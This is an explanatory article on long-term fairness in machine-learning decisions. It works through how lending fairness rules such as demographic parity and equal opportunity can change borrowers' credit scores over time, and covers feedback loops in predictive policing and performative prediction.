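# Fairness when decisions change the population: delayed effects, causal models and people who leave

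## What does a fairness test miss when decisions change the people they judge?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on predictions treat groups of people, such as races or sexes, equitably. Banks use predictions to choose borrowers, and employers, colleges and courts use them similarly. The field's standard tests, which researchers call static, compare groups within one set of people and one set of decisions. Researchers who work on long-term fairness study what happens when the same decision-maker returns to the same population after the earlier decisions have had their effects. They usually object that a static test covers a single snapshot, a complaint that recurs throughout *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024).

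### One lender, two groups, two rounds

In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Each applicant has a credit score, which determines the chance that they would repay a loan. That chance is the applicant's qualification. The lender's policy is the rule that turns a score into a yes or a no. This lender uses a threshold policy, which accepts everyone at or above a cut-off score. A group's acceptance rate is the share of its applicants the lender accepts.

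The lender wants equal acceptance rates. Group B has more high scores, so the lender sets the cut-off at 700 for B and 600 for A, and accepts 50 people from each. A borrower who repays gains 100 points and one who defaults loses 100, while rejected applicants keep their scores. This is a simplified version of the model that Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They note that using a different cut-off for each group may cause legal problems, but that some fairness criteria generally can't be met otherwise.

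| Score | Chance of repaying | A, round 1 | A, round 2 | B, round 1 | B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 50 | 62 | 20 | 20 |
| 600 | 60% | 30 | 2 | 30 | 35 |
| 700 | 90% | 20 | 18 | 50 | 0 |
| 800 | 95% | 0 | 18 | 0 | 45 |

In round 2 the lender applies the same cut-offs and accepts 38 people from A and 45 from B, because the earlier loans changed borrowers' scores. Twelve borrowers from group A who started at 600 defaulted and are now below their cut-off. Only five from group B defaulted and fell below theirs, because nine in ten people repay at B's cut-off score.

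### The static criteria

A static fairness criterion is a condition that decisions must meet on one fixed population at one time. Three such criteria are very common. In what follows, G is a person's group, D = 1 if the lender accepts the person, and Y = 1 if the person would repay.

- Demographic parity: both groups have the same acceptance rate. P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity: people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
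- Equal error rates, or "equalized odds": the same equality holds among people who would repay and also among people who would default. P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which raises two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving people likely to repay in one group and people likely to default in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender who could foresee every default would violate demographic parity by lending to exactly the people who would repay. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit that lending.

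In round 1, the invented lender satisfies demographic parity exactly. It also comes within a percentage point of equal opportunity, accepting 36 of the 56 people in A who would repay (64%) and 45 of the 71 in B (63%). It fails equalized odds because it accepts 32% of the people in A who would default but only 17% of those in B.

### What the formulas leave out

Liu and colleagues write the criteria in a form that makes the missing element easy to find. For one group, let π(x) be the share of people with score x, τ(x) the chance that the policy accepts someone with that score, and ρ(x) the chance that such a person repays. The acceptance rate is then

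β = Σ π(x) τ(x),

summing over all scores, and the chance of acceptance among people who would repay (the true positive rate) is

TPR = Σ π(x) ρ(x) τ(x) / Σ π(x) ρ(x).

Demographic parity makes β equal across groups and equal opportunity makes TPR equal, but both take π as given. The policy τ helps determine the next π, as the table shows, and neither formula accounts for this. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) trace the omission to the assumption that all decisions can be judged simultaneously, as a batch. The usual ways of scoring a predictive model already make this assumption, even when fairness isn't being considered. They add that the same methods treat each decision separately, although refusing a loan to one family member may affect whether another can repay.

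The criteria also count only the people who apply. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy a criterion among applicants even when the process that leads people to apply is unfair, for example because of the lender's own advertising or a discouraging conversation before the form. This gets worse over several rounds, because the policy itself affects who applies later. Suppose that 16 of the 62 people in group A with a score of 500 give up and don't apply in round 2. The lender now accepts 38 of 84 applicants from A, which is 45%, the same as for B. Demographic parity holds again because people from group A left.

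Fairness tests can also miss what a decision does to a person afterwards. Hardt and colleagues call their own criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group. With two possible decisions, two outcomes and two groups, that distribution consists of eight numbers. Two lenders could have the same eight numbers, and so get the same result on every oblivious criterion, even if a default lowers the scores of one lender's customers by a few points and ruins the other's customers for a decade. In a milder example, the invented lender still comes close to equal opportunity in round 2, at 58% for A and 60% for B, although the gap between the groups' average scores has grown from 60 points to 78.

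Fairness criteria can still accurately describe a single moment, but enforcing one in every round may not produce fairness over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) presents this as a central finding of the field, and Liu and colleagues showed that a fairness rule can even lower the scores of the group it is meant to help.

### Three kinds of feedback

In engineering, feedback means that a system's output returns to it as an input. Decisions can create feedback in three ways: by changing people, by changing who takes part, or by changing only what gets recorded. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give a finer classification in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They drew the decision process as a chain of components and distinguished five loops by which component the decision acts on. These five loops fit fairly easily into the three groups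 above.

Three of the feedback loops change people or their results. In the individual loop, the decision alters the trait itself, as when a news feed shifts its readers' opinions or a student works harder because a college has published what it wants. In the feature loop, the decision alters the measurement of the trait. For example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, whether or not the borrower has become more reliable. In the outcome loop, the decision alters the result being predicted, as when a lender charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Only one of the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed dealt with the outcome loop.

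The difference between a trait and its measurement matters most when people respond deliberately. Pagan and colleagues call these cases adversarial, though the word is too harsh for some of them. An applicant who studies and becomes better prepared has changed the trait. Drilling for the admissions test alone, or opening extra credit lines to look like a better borrower, may change only the score. Pagan and colleagues criticize much of the literature for blurring this distinction, since researchers assume that qualifications change when they often mean only that the observable features do.

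In the sampling loop, decisions change who takes part. For example, rejected applicants stop applying, or speakers with an accent give up on a voice assistant that keeps misrecognizing their speech. Their group then makes up a smaller share of the people who remain.

The remaining loop, which Pagan and colleagues call the machine-learning model loop, changes only the data. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, a gap known as selective labels. It then trains its next model on the applicants the last one approved, and this can happen even if nobody's behaviour changes.

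Feedback can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommendation system that began by underestimating one group's interest in an item. As clicks came in, the feature loop corrected the estimate, and the bias was close to zero after 50,000 steps.

### Patrols and the records they make

Predictive policing is the best-studied case of a feedback loop in which decisions change the records used for later decisions. Software forecasts crime from past crime records, commanders send patrols where the forecasts are highest, and the crimes those patrols come across and record go into the next forecast.

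In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm of one vendor, PredPol, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas were about 200 times the level elsewhere, while estimates from a national health survey put drug use at a fairly even rate across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. Uneven initial records are enough to produce this disparity without feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The gap between forecasts for targeted places and those for the rest of the city then kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, and the exercise was hypothetical. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police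 Bias* (2016), describes what would have happened if Oakland had used the algorithm.

The mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) makes it clearer why the forecasts run away. One officer covers two areas, north and south. An urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in the north and black balls for recorded crimes in the south. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other area add no balls that day.

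If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles in the long run at a random value drawn from the Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The value therefore depends on the old records and on luck, and no amount of patrolling reveals that the areas are alike. If the rates differ slightly, at 10% in the north and 11% in the south, patrols in proportion to crime would spend about 52% of their time in the south. In the urn model, however, the share going south tends to 100% with probability 1.

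Crimes that residents report are recorded regardless of where the officer is, which softens the effect but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues correct for it by discounting each discovered crime according to how likely the patrol was to be there. If the officer spends 90% of days in the north, the department discards 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and 10% of those the officer finds in the south. The urn then converges to the true ratio. Their proof assumes that discovered and reported crimes both track real crime, and they concede that the correction might fail otherwise.

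A more realistic simulation gave mixed results. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where recent crimes cluster, over 300 simulated days. Both methods produced the feedback loop. Under PredPol, the distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight scenarios, but PredPol was also fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing on average over the period. Its patrols drifted toward Black neighbourhoods when the data covered aggravated assault, and toward white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when the data covered all crimes. The inequality did not grow steadily, because shifts in reported crime sometimes reversed the trend for a while.

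Semsar and colleagues also describe an earlier randomized field trial, which found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. This offers limited reassurance, because the trial didn't measure where patrols end up after long use of the algorithm. Also, if ordinary hot-spot policing has the same loop, comparing the two would not expose it.

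### Loops that run together

All five loops can act at once, and Pagan and colleagues find all of them in lending, where a loan decision can affect creditworthiness, the credit score, the chance of default on this loan, the data for the next model, and who applies next time. In policing, patrols may deter crime as well as affect how much of it is recorded, but the urn and the Baltimore simulation both hold the true crime rates fixed. Pagan and colleagues cite a model of inspections in which violations fall at the sites that inspectors visit and rise at the ones they neglect. Fewer recorded crimes in a district could therefore mean less crime, or fewer officers there to record it.

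The lender faces the same ambiguity. Group A's acceptance rate could rise because scores improved or because people with low scores left, and the lender can't tell which from the rate alone. The remedies also differ. Reweighting the records, as Ensign and colleagues propose for patrols, corrects an estimate distorted by sampling. It does nothing for the twelve borrowers who defaulted and fell below the cut-off, whose low scores are accurate, or for the sixteen people who no longer apply.

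## Can a fairness rule harm the group it is meant to protect?

In the earlier example, equal acceptance rates raised group A's average score by 22 points, even though some borrowers defaulted. A default lowered a borrower's score by no more than a repayment raised it, so a loan raised the expected score of anyone more likely than not to repay. If a default lowers a score by more than a repayment raises it, equal acceptance rates can lower the average score of the group they are meant to help. Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a model with a single round of decisions.

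### The one-step model

To the earlier notation (π for the share of a group at each score, τ for the chance of acceptance, ρ for the chance of repayment) the model adds two functions. The bank's expected profit on a loan to someone with score x is

u(x) = u₊ ρ(x) + u₋ (1 − ρ(x)),

where u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, is the loss on a default. The borrower's expected score change is

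Δ(x) = c₊ ρ(x) + c₋ (1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, also negative, is the penalty for defaulting. Rejected applicants again keep their scores, so the average score of the whole group changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

The bank's total profit has the same form, with u(x) in place of Δ(x) and each group weighted by its share of the population. The bank maximises this profit, either without constraint or subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity. So in this model, the bank satisfies a fairness criterion in whatever way reduces its profit least.

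The same equations that describe lending can describe college admissions, where a student may or may not graduate, though Liu and colleagues doubt that one number can summarise an applicant. The model needs an account of how a decision leads to an outcome, but not of how race affects income or anything else in the data.

### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank starts by accepting nobody in a group and gradually lowers the cut-off until it accepts everyone. The outcome curve plots Δμ against the acceptance rate. Its slope at any point is Δ(x) for the person at the cut-off, because that person is the next to get a loan. Each new borrower's score is no higher than the last one's, so the slope never rises and the curve is concave. For most groups the curve rises, flattens and then drops, but it drops from the start if nobody in the group is likely enough to repay.

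Liu and colleagues use the curve to define two kinds of harm. A policy does active harm to a group if the group's average score falls (Δμ < 0). It does relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would have under plain profit maximisation. A policy can therefore do relative harm while raising every group's average.

The curve shows only threshold policies, which is enough because, for any given acceptance rate, accepting people from the top score down is best for both the bank and the group's average.

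### A worked example

Suppose a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. Then Δ = 225ρ − 150, and a loan helps the borrower on average if the chance of repaying is above 2/3. Suppose also that the bank loses 4 on each default for every 1 it earns on a repaid loan. Then u = 5ρ − 4, and the bank breaks even when the chance of repaying is 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Bank's expected profit | Expected score change |
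|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 75% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 25% | −2 | −60 |

Without a fairness rule, a bank that maximises profit lends only to people with a 0.9 chance of repaying. It accepts 20% of group A and 75% of group B, and group A's average score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points.

A's outcome curve keeps rising past that rate because people with a 0.7 chance also gain on average. It peaks at a 50% acceptance rate, where A's average is up by 10.5 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 12.75 points. Each further percentage point of acceptance lowers the gain by 0.6 points. The gain falls back to 10.5 points at a rate of about 54%, where relative harm begins, and to zero at about 71%, where active harm begins.

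Now impose demographic parity on 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are from A. The bank has to choose one acceptance rate for both groups. Raising it by one percentage point brings in one more person from A and nine from B. Between 50% and 75%, the new borrower from A has a 0.4 chance of repaying and loses the bank 2, while the nine from B earn it 4.5. The bank keeps going. Above 75% it has run out of good borrowers in both groups, so it stops there. A's average changes by

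0.2 × 52.5 + 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.25 × (−60) = −2.25.

If 300 of the 1,000 applicants are from A, raising the approval rate by one percentage point adds three people from A and seven from B. Above 50%, the three lose the bank 6 and the seven earn it only 3.5, so the bank stops at 50%, which is the peak of A's curve, at +12.75. The same rule applied to the same two groups therefore harms A when A is a tenth of the population but helps it as much as possible when A is three tenths. When A is small, the bank equalises the rates by making bad loans to A because that costs it less than giving up good loans to B.

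Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same percentage of the people who would repay in each group. Among every 100 people in A, 18 + 21 + 20 = 59 would repay. Among every 100 in B, 67.5 + 10 = 77.5 would. A bank that maximises profit lends to 18/59 = 31% of the people in A who would repay and 67.5/77.5 = 87% of those in B.

When A is 10% of the population, there are 900 people in B for every 100 in A. Near the top, raising the share of repayers who get loans by one percentage point in both groups means lending to 0.59 more repayers in A. That takes about 1.5 loans to people with a 0.4 chance of repaying, and the bank loses 2.95 on them. In B it takes about 7.75 loans to people with a 0.9 chance, which earn 3.9. So the bank raises A's share all the way to 87%. It must then lend to 0.871 × 59 = 51.4 repayers out of every 100 people in A. The two better-placed sets of borrowers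 supply 39, so the other 12.4 have to come from people with a 0.4 chance, which takes 12.4/0.4 = 31 loans. A's acceptance rate reaches 81%, and its average score changes by 12.75 − 0.31 × 60, or about −5.8 points.

Equal opportunity harms A more than demographic parity does here because a third of A's would-be repayers are mixed in with people who will probably default. The ranking reverses if A makes up 15% of the population. Demographic parity still gives −2.25, while equal opportunity stops at a 50% acceptance rate and gives +12.75.

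### When each policy does harm

Profit maximisation can't do active harm if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score (u(x) > 0 implies Δ(x) > 0). Liu and colleagues assume this because a bank can lose the whole loan but can earn only the interest. Under this assumption, the bank lends only to people who gain on average, so every term in the sum for Δμ is positive. The assumption holds in the example because the bank's break-even point, 0.8, is above the borrower's, 2/3.

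That is plausible for ordinary credit and less so for very expensive credit. A lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.5. It would profit from lending to people with a 0.6 chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by 15 points on average. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that profit-maximising loans can hurt borrowers.

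Demographic parity does active harm when two things hold together. Accepting A at the rate the bank would freely choose for B must lower A's average, and A must be a small enough part of the population. In the example B's rate is 75%, which is past A's zero crossing at 71%. The limit on A's share comes from the bank's profits on the people at the cut-off when A's curve crosses zero, u_A = −2 and u_B = 0.5:

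g_A < 1 / (1 − u_A/u_B) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

The rule helps A when A's share is between 20% and 50%. Above 50%, the bank prefers to cut B down to A's 20%, so A gains nothing from the rule.

Equal opportunity can overshoot for the same reasons, with the true positive rate in place of the acceptance rate. It can also do relative harm by making the bank lend too little to A, which demographic parity never does as long as the bank would accept a larger share of B than of A without a fairness rule. Liu and colleagues construct an example with a break-even score of 4 and repayment chances proportional to the score. In one version, 80% of A have a score of 5 and 20% have a score of 1, while 90% of B have a score of 5 and 10% have a score of 3. A clearly has the lower scores overall. But a bank that maximises profit without a fairness rule lends to 95% of the would-be repayers in A and only 94%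 of those in B, because the people it rejects in A are so unlikely to repay that few of them are would-be repayers. If A is a small enough minority, the bank meets the equal opportunity rule by rejecting a few people in A with a score of 5, to whom it would otherwise have lent.

Liu and colleagues found settings that favour each criterion and concluded that neither is safer in general. They proved that equal opportunity is safer under three fairly restrictive conditions. The score distributions of A and B must have the same shape, with B's shifted upwards. The chance of repaying must rise linearly with the score. Lending to everyone in A with an above-average score must raise A's average. The distributions in the worked example have different shapes, so the proof doesn't cover them.

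### The 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The scores run from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues compared Black and non-Hispanic white people, and took their population shares, 18% and 82%, from national figures. They used the same score changes as in the worked example, +75 and −150.

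When the bank lost 4 on each default for every 1 it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity did not, and its effect was close to that of profit maximisation. When the bank lost 10 instead of 4, neither criterion lowered the group's average score. A bank with that ratio breaks even only when the chance of repayment is about 0.91, so it turns away many people who would gain from a loan, and a fairness rule can increase its lending by more before the average score falls.

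The two criteria therefore rank in the opposite order from the worked example with A at 10%. The theory allows this because the ranking depends on the shapes of the distributions and on the population shares. The shares are debatable. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, which reuses these data, reports that 12% of the Black and white people in the sample are Black. A smaller Black share would, if anything, make the bank overlend even more under demographic parity.

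The harm was calculated from real scores and repayment rates, and the result depends on assumed score changes of 75 and 150 points. Nobody followed these people to see what a loan did to their scores. Experiments that assign loans at random could measure what loans do to people near the cut-off. The data's age matters less than it might seem, because racial gaps in credit scores are still large. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit-bureau records to Census data and found that these gaps emerge by age 25 and persist through life. Bogan (2025), in *Discussant Comments* on that research, put the average gap between Black and white people at about 100 points.

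### What if rejection hurts too?

The most obvious objection is that refusing someone a loan can also harm them. They may lose a job because they can't buy a car, or turn to a worse lender. Liu and colleagues reply that a refusal lowers a credit score only slightly compared with a default. They add that wrongful refusals show up in their model as a growing gap between the groups. In the worked example, profit maximisation raises B's average by 39.4 points and A's by 10.5. This counts as neither active nor relative harm to A, although A is now about 29 points further behind.

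They also show how to include the harm of being rejected, by adding the effect on people the bank turns down to the effect on people it accepts. Their results hold as long as the benefit of acceptance over rejection still rises with the score and profit maximisation still doesn't lower the group's average score.

That last condition may be hard to meet. Suppose that each rejected applicant in the worked example loses 10 points, with A at 10% of the population. Profit maximisation rejects 80% of A, so A's gain shrinks from 10.5 to 2.5. Demographic parity rejects 25%, so its result goes from −2.25 to −4.75, which is still worse for A. But if each rejected applicant loses 30 points, the figures are −13.5 for profit maximisation and −9.75 for demographic parity. Profit maximisation becomes the worse of the two for A once the loss exceeds about 23 points. The size of the loss surely varies by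 setting. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* gives the example of a patient who gets no worse on an ineffective treatment but deteriorates without any, so rejection does more harm there than a mistaken acceptance.

### One step, one average

The model also stops after one round. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the designers of a lending system usually know when they will review it, and that over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. The model can still be applied repeatedly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the model's equations translate easily into performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later used on. Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a toolkit for simulating long-run effects, also uses lending as an example.

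Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, changed both assumptions at once, with many rounds and a cost for rejection. They track a group's average chance of repaying, m, which moves each round to

m′ = b p m₊ + n (1 − p),

where p is the share of the group that gets loans and m₊ is those borrowers' average chance of repaying. The factor b is slightly below 1, because defaults hurt more than repayments help, and n is a low level towards which rejection pulls people.

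In this model, a bank that plans ahead and treats each group separately can push the groups permanently apart. In one numerical case, groups that start with an average chance of at least 0.76 end at 0.976, and all others end at 0.617. If the bank has to obey demographic parity, equal opportunity or any of a family of similar rules, the groups converge. Williams and Kolter also ran the model on the 2003 credit scores. Both criteria eventually left Black and white people better off than they started, though demographic parity lowered the white group's average at first.

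This result is much more favorable to fairness rules, but it depends on equally strong assumptions. The formula assumes that everyone in a group rises and falls together, and Williams and Kolter say they don't claim it fits any particular data. Convergence also fails, except in trivial cases, when the bank misjudges one group's repayment chances more than the other's. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a loss after one round will last.

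Judging a policy by the average change in credit score also assumes a particular way of weighing repayments against defaults. Under demographic parity with A at 10%, 49 of every 100 people in A repay and gain 75 points, while 26 default and lose 150, for an average change of −2.25. Under profit maximisation, 18 repay and 2 default. Parity is worse on average, but someone who thinks that 31 more successes are worth 24 more defaults would prefer it. Someone who thinks that a default can wreck a life might find that even −2.25 understates the harm. Liu and colleagues leave the spread of outcomes and the effects on individuals to future work. They do note that many of their results hold if Δ stands for a change in well-being instead of a credit score, though applying the results this way requires a measure of well-being.

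### When the scores are too low

The analysis so far assumes that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. If it instead systematically underestimates that chance for group A, it lends to fewer people in A than it would with accurate scores. This is true whether the bank maximises profit without a fairness rule or under demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. A fairness rule that increases lending to A is then more likely to help the group.

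In the worked example, suppose the people in A whom the bank rates at 0.7 actually have a 0.85 chance of repaying. A loan now raises their scores by 41 points on average instead of 7.5. The bank doesn't know this, so with A at 10% its decisions stay the same, but the result of demographic parity changes from −2.25 to +7.9. Demographic parity therefore no longer causes active harm, but it still causes relative harm because profit maximisation gives +10.5.

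Evidence on whether real credit scores underestimate Black borrowers is mixed. The Census Bureau's version of *Credit Access in the United States* found that group differences in scores understate the differences in delinquency, meaning late or missed payments. By that test, scores are, if anything, too high for the group with more delinquency. A test based on a different definition of bias gave the opposite result. The argument from underestimation is sound in theory, but a lender would need to check it against its own repayment records before relying on it.

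The accuracy of the scores also depends on how much the bank spends on them. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2022 result in which a rule requiring equal impact leaves everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms have less reason to invest in accurate models. The one-step model can't represent this other kind of harm because it takes the scores as given.

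### Aiming at the outcome directly

If the worry is that a rule might lower A's scores, the bank could simply try to raise them. Liu and colleagues propose that it choose the policy for A that solves

maximise Δμ_A, subject to giving up less than δ in profit,

where δ is a budget set in advance. The solution is again a threshold policy. The bank lends to A up to the peak of the outcome curve, or until the budget runs out, whichever comes first.

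In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 applicants are from A, and the bank earns 347.5 if it maximises profit without constraints. To reach the peak, it must lend to 30 more people in A, each with a 0.7 chance of repaying. These loans reduce its profit by 15, or about 4%, and bring the total rise in A's average to 12.75 points. If the bank gave up only 5 in profit, it could make ten of these loans, for a total rise of 11.25 points.

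| Policy, with A at 10% | Change in A's average | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | +10.5 | 0% |
| Demographic parity | −2.25 | 19% |
| Equal opportunity | −5.8 | 22% |
| Outcome-based policy | +12.75 | 4% |

The comparison somewhat favors the outcome-based policy, because the table judges it by the same number it targets. But it does better even where demographic parity works well. With A at 30%, both policies give A +12.75, but parity does so partly by refusing 175 people in B whom the bank would otherwise have accepted. The outcome-based policy doesn't change decisions in B.

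Rolf and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, developed this into a general trade-off between profit and welfare. Each applicant gets a predicted profit p and a predicted welfare gain w, and the decision-maker accepts the applicant if

(1 − α) p + α w ≥ 0,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare. If welfare means the expected score change, a small α is enough to bring in the people with a 0.7 chance. No value of α brings in those with a 0.4 chance, because both they and the bank expect to lose.

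Rolf and colleagues also proved that maximising profit under demographic parity is equivalent to using a rule of this kind with odd welfare scores. Accepting anyone from the disadvantaged group never counts as a loss of welfare, and accepting anyone from the advantaged group never counts as a gain. This explains the harm in the worked example well. Under the constraint, a loan to someone in A with a 0.4 chance of repaying counts in the bank's favour, although the borrower can be expected to lose 60 points.

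The outcome-based approach needs a decent estimate of Δ or w, and welfare is usually harder to measure than profit. Rolf and colleagues showed that prediction errors lower the combined objective by at most the weighted sum of the average errors in p and w. They then tried the method on a stand-in problem, choosing which abalone (a kind of shellfish) to harvest for profit without depleting the stock. Models trained on 33 animals still gave a usable trade-off, but with 16 the welfare predictions were so poor that putting any weight on welfare reduced it.

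## Does fairness still cost the decision-maker once people have responded?

In the worked example where group A is 10% of the population, demographic parity cost the bank 19% of its profit and the outcome-based policy cost it 4%. Both figures cover only the round in which the bank made the loans. Borrowers who repay come back with higher scores, so a loan that loses a little money now may lead to one that earns money later. Over several rounds, fairness could therefore cost the bank a smaller share of its profit, or even increase its profit.

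### The trade-off curve

Researchers usually draw the trade-off between fairness and the decision-maker's loss as a curve. They use a fixed set of past records to calculate the loss and some measure of unfairness for each possible policy. They then discard any policy if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other. Among the remaining policies, which are called Pareto-optimal, switching to a less unfair one always increases the loss. Wilms and Heitz (2026) characterised this curve in *Fairness vs Performance* across all possible decision rules, including those that use group membership.

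How much profit a lender gives up for fairness depends on the definition of fairness. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions on a set of German loan records. Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Egalitarian fairness makes the groups equal, which a lender can also achieve by treating the better-off group worse. With a separate cut-off for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit under the Rawlsian definition, but less than 75% if it removed all egalitarian unfairness.

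To pick a point on the curve, the decision-maker can choose a fairness weight λ between 0 and 1 and find the policy that minimises

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness.

With a weight of 0, the decision-maker ignores fairness. The records date from before deployment, so the curve doesn't account for how the chosen policy might change who applies or what scores they have.

### Judging a policy by the population it produces

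Performative prediction drops that assumption. In the framework that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out in *Performative Prediction*, each model θ produces its own population, D(θ). Its performative risk is its average loss on that population:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), for people Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the population that this one has produced. A decision-maker who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model.

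Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model and the optimal model can differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The last term is the prediction's influence on the coin. If the loss is the squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% heads when X is +1, which is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the true probability under that model is 77%. It still has the lower expected loss (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable.

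Retraining repeatedly leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population doesn't react too strongly. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

### The break-even applicant

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo applied this idea to the trade-off curve. They took the policies that are Pareto-optimal on the old records and tested each one in an adapted version of the one-step score model, to see which still looked sensible when the same people applied again.

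Their argument depends on the applicant at the bank's break-even point, who in the worked example has a 0.8 chance of repaying. Suppose that repaying one loan would raise this chance to 0.9. If the bank refuses the loan, the person returns with a chance no higher than before, and the bank expects to earn nothing from them. If it lends, there is a 0.8 chance that they repay and return as a customer worth 0.5 in expected profit, and a 0.2 chance that they default, in which case the bank turns them away at no further cost. So the loan costs the bank nothing on average this round and adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to its expected profit in the next.

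In general, the bank's later gain from accepting this person is

c (α⁺ − c̄),

where c is the loss on a default, c̄ is the break-even chance of repaying and α⁺ is the person's chance after they have repaid once. The formula doesn't include the points a borrower loses by defaulting, because the bank just refuses people whose scores have dropped. The gain is therefore positive whenever repaying one loan makes a borrower at all more likely to repay another. That is an easy condition to meet, and it doesn't require the average borrower to benefit.

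Lending to people just below the break-even point loses the bank very little now and brings nearly the same gain later. Lowering group A's cut-off slightly therefore reduces the bank's later loss. A small Rawlsian fairness weight does this without raising any other group's cut-off.

Lowering the cut-off also doesn't reduce fairness later, if fairness is measured by the rejection rate of the worse-off group. If the policy stays the same, borrowers who repay stay above the cut-off and rejected applicants stay below it. Only defaulters can cross it, so a lower cut-off can't leave a group with more rejections in the next round. This assumes that rejected people never improve their scores on their own.

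Valdrighi and colleagues conclude that every weight below some value λ† is dominated, meaning that a larger weight would reduce either the bank's later loss or later unfairness without increasing the other.

Equalising the groups is different because it can also raise group B's cut-off. The bank then turns away break-even applicants from B and gives up the later profit on them. A larger weight is sure to do better only if the gain on A outweighs this loss on B, and if A doesn't overtake B and open a gap in the other direction.

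### Half a million simulated applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the 2003 credit scores. The lender earned 1 on each repaid loan and lost 5 on each default. A default lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered the applicant's score by 50. They found the best policy for each of 200 fairness weights, deployed it once, and applied it again to the changed scores. Without a fairness weight, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

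| Points gained by repaying | Rawlsian weights dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | 550 |

With a 75-point gain, for instance, a lender that had chosen a weight of 0.1 could have moved to 0.19 without worsening its later loss or later fairness. The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same throughout. The weights don't transfer to other lenders, because the researchers rescaled loss and unfairness to fit this simulation. The cut-offs are more informative, and a drop of 35 to 105 points is a large change in lending.

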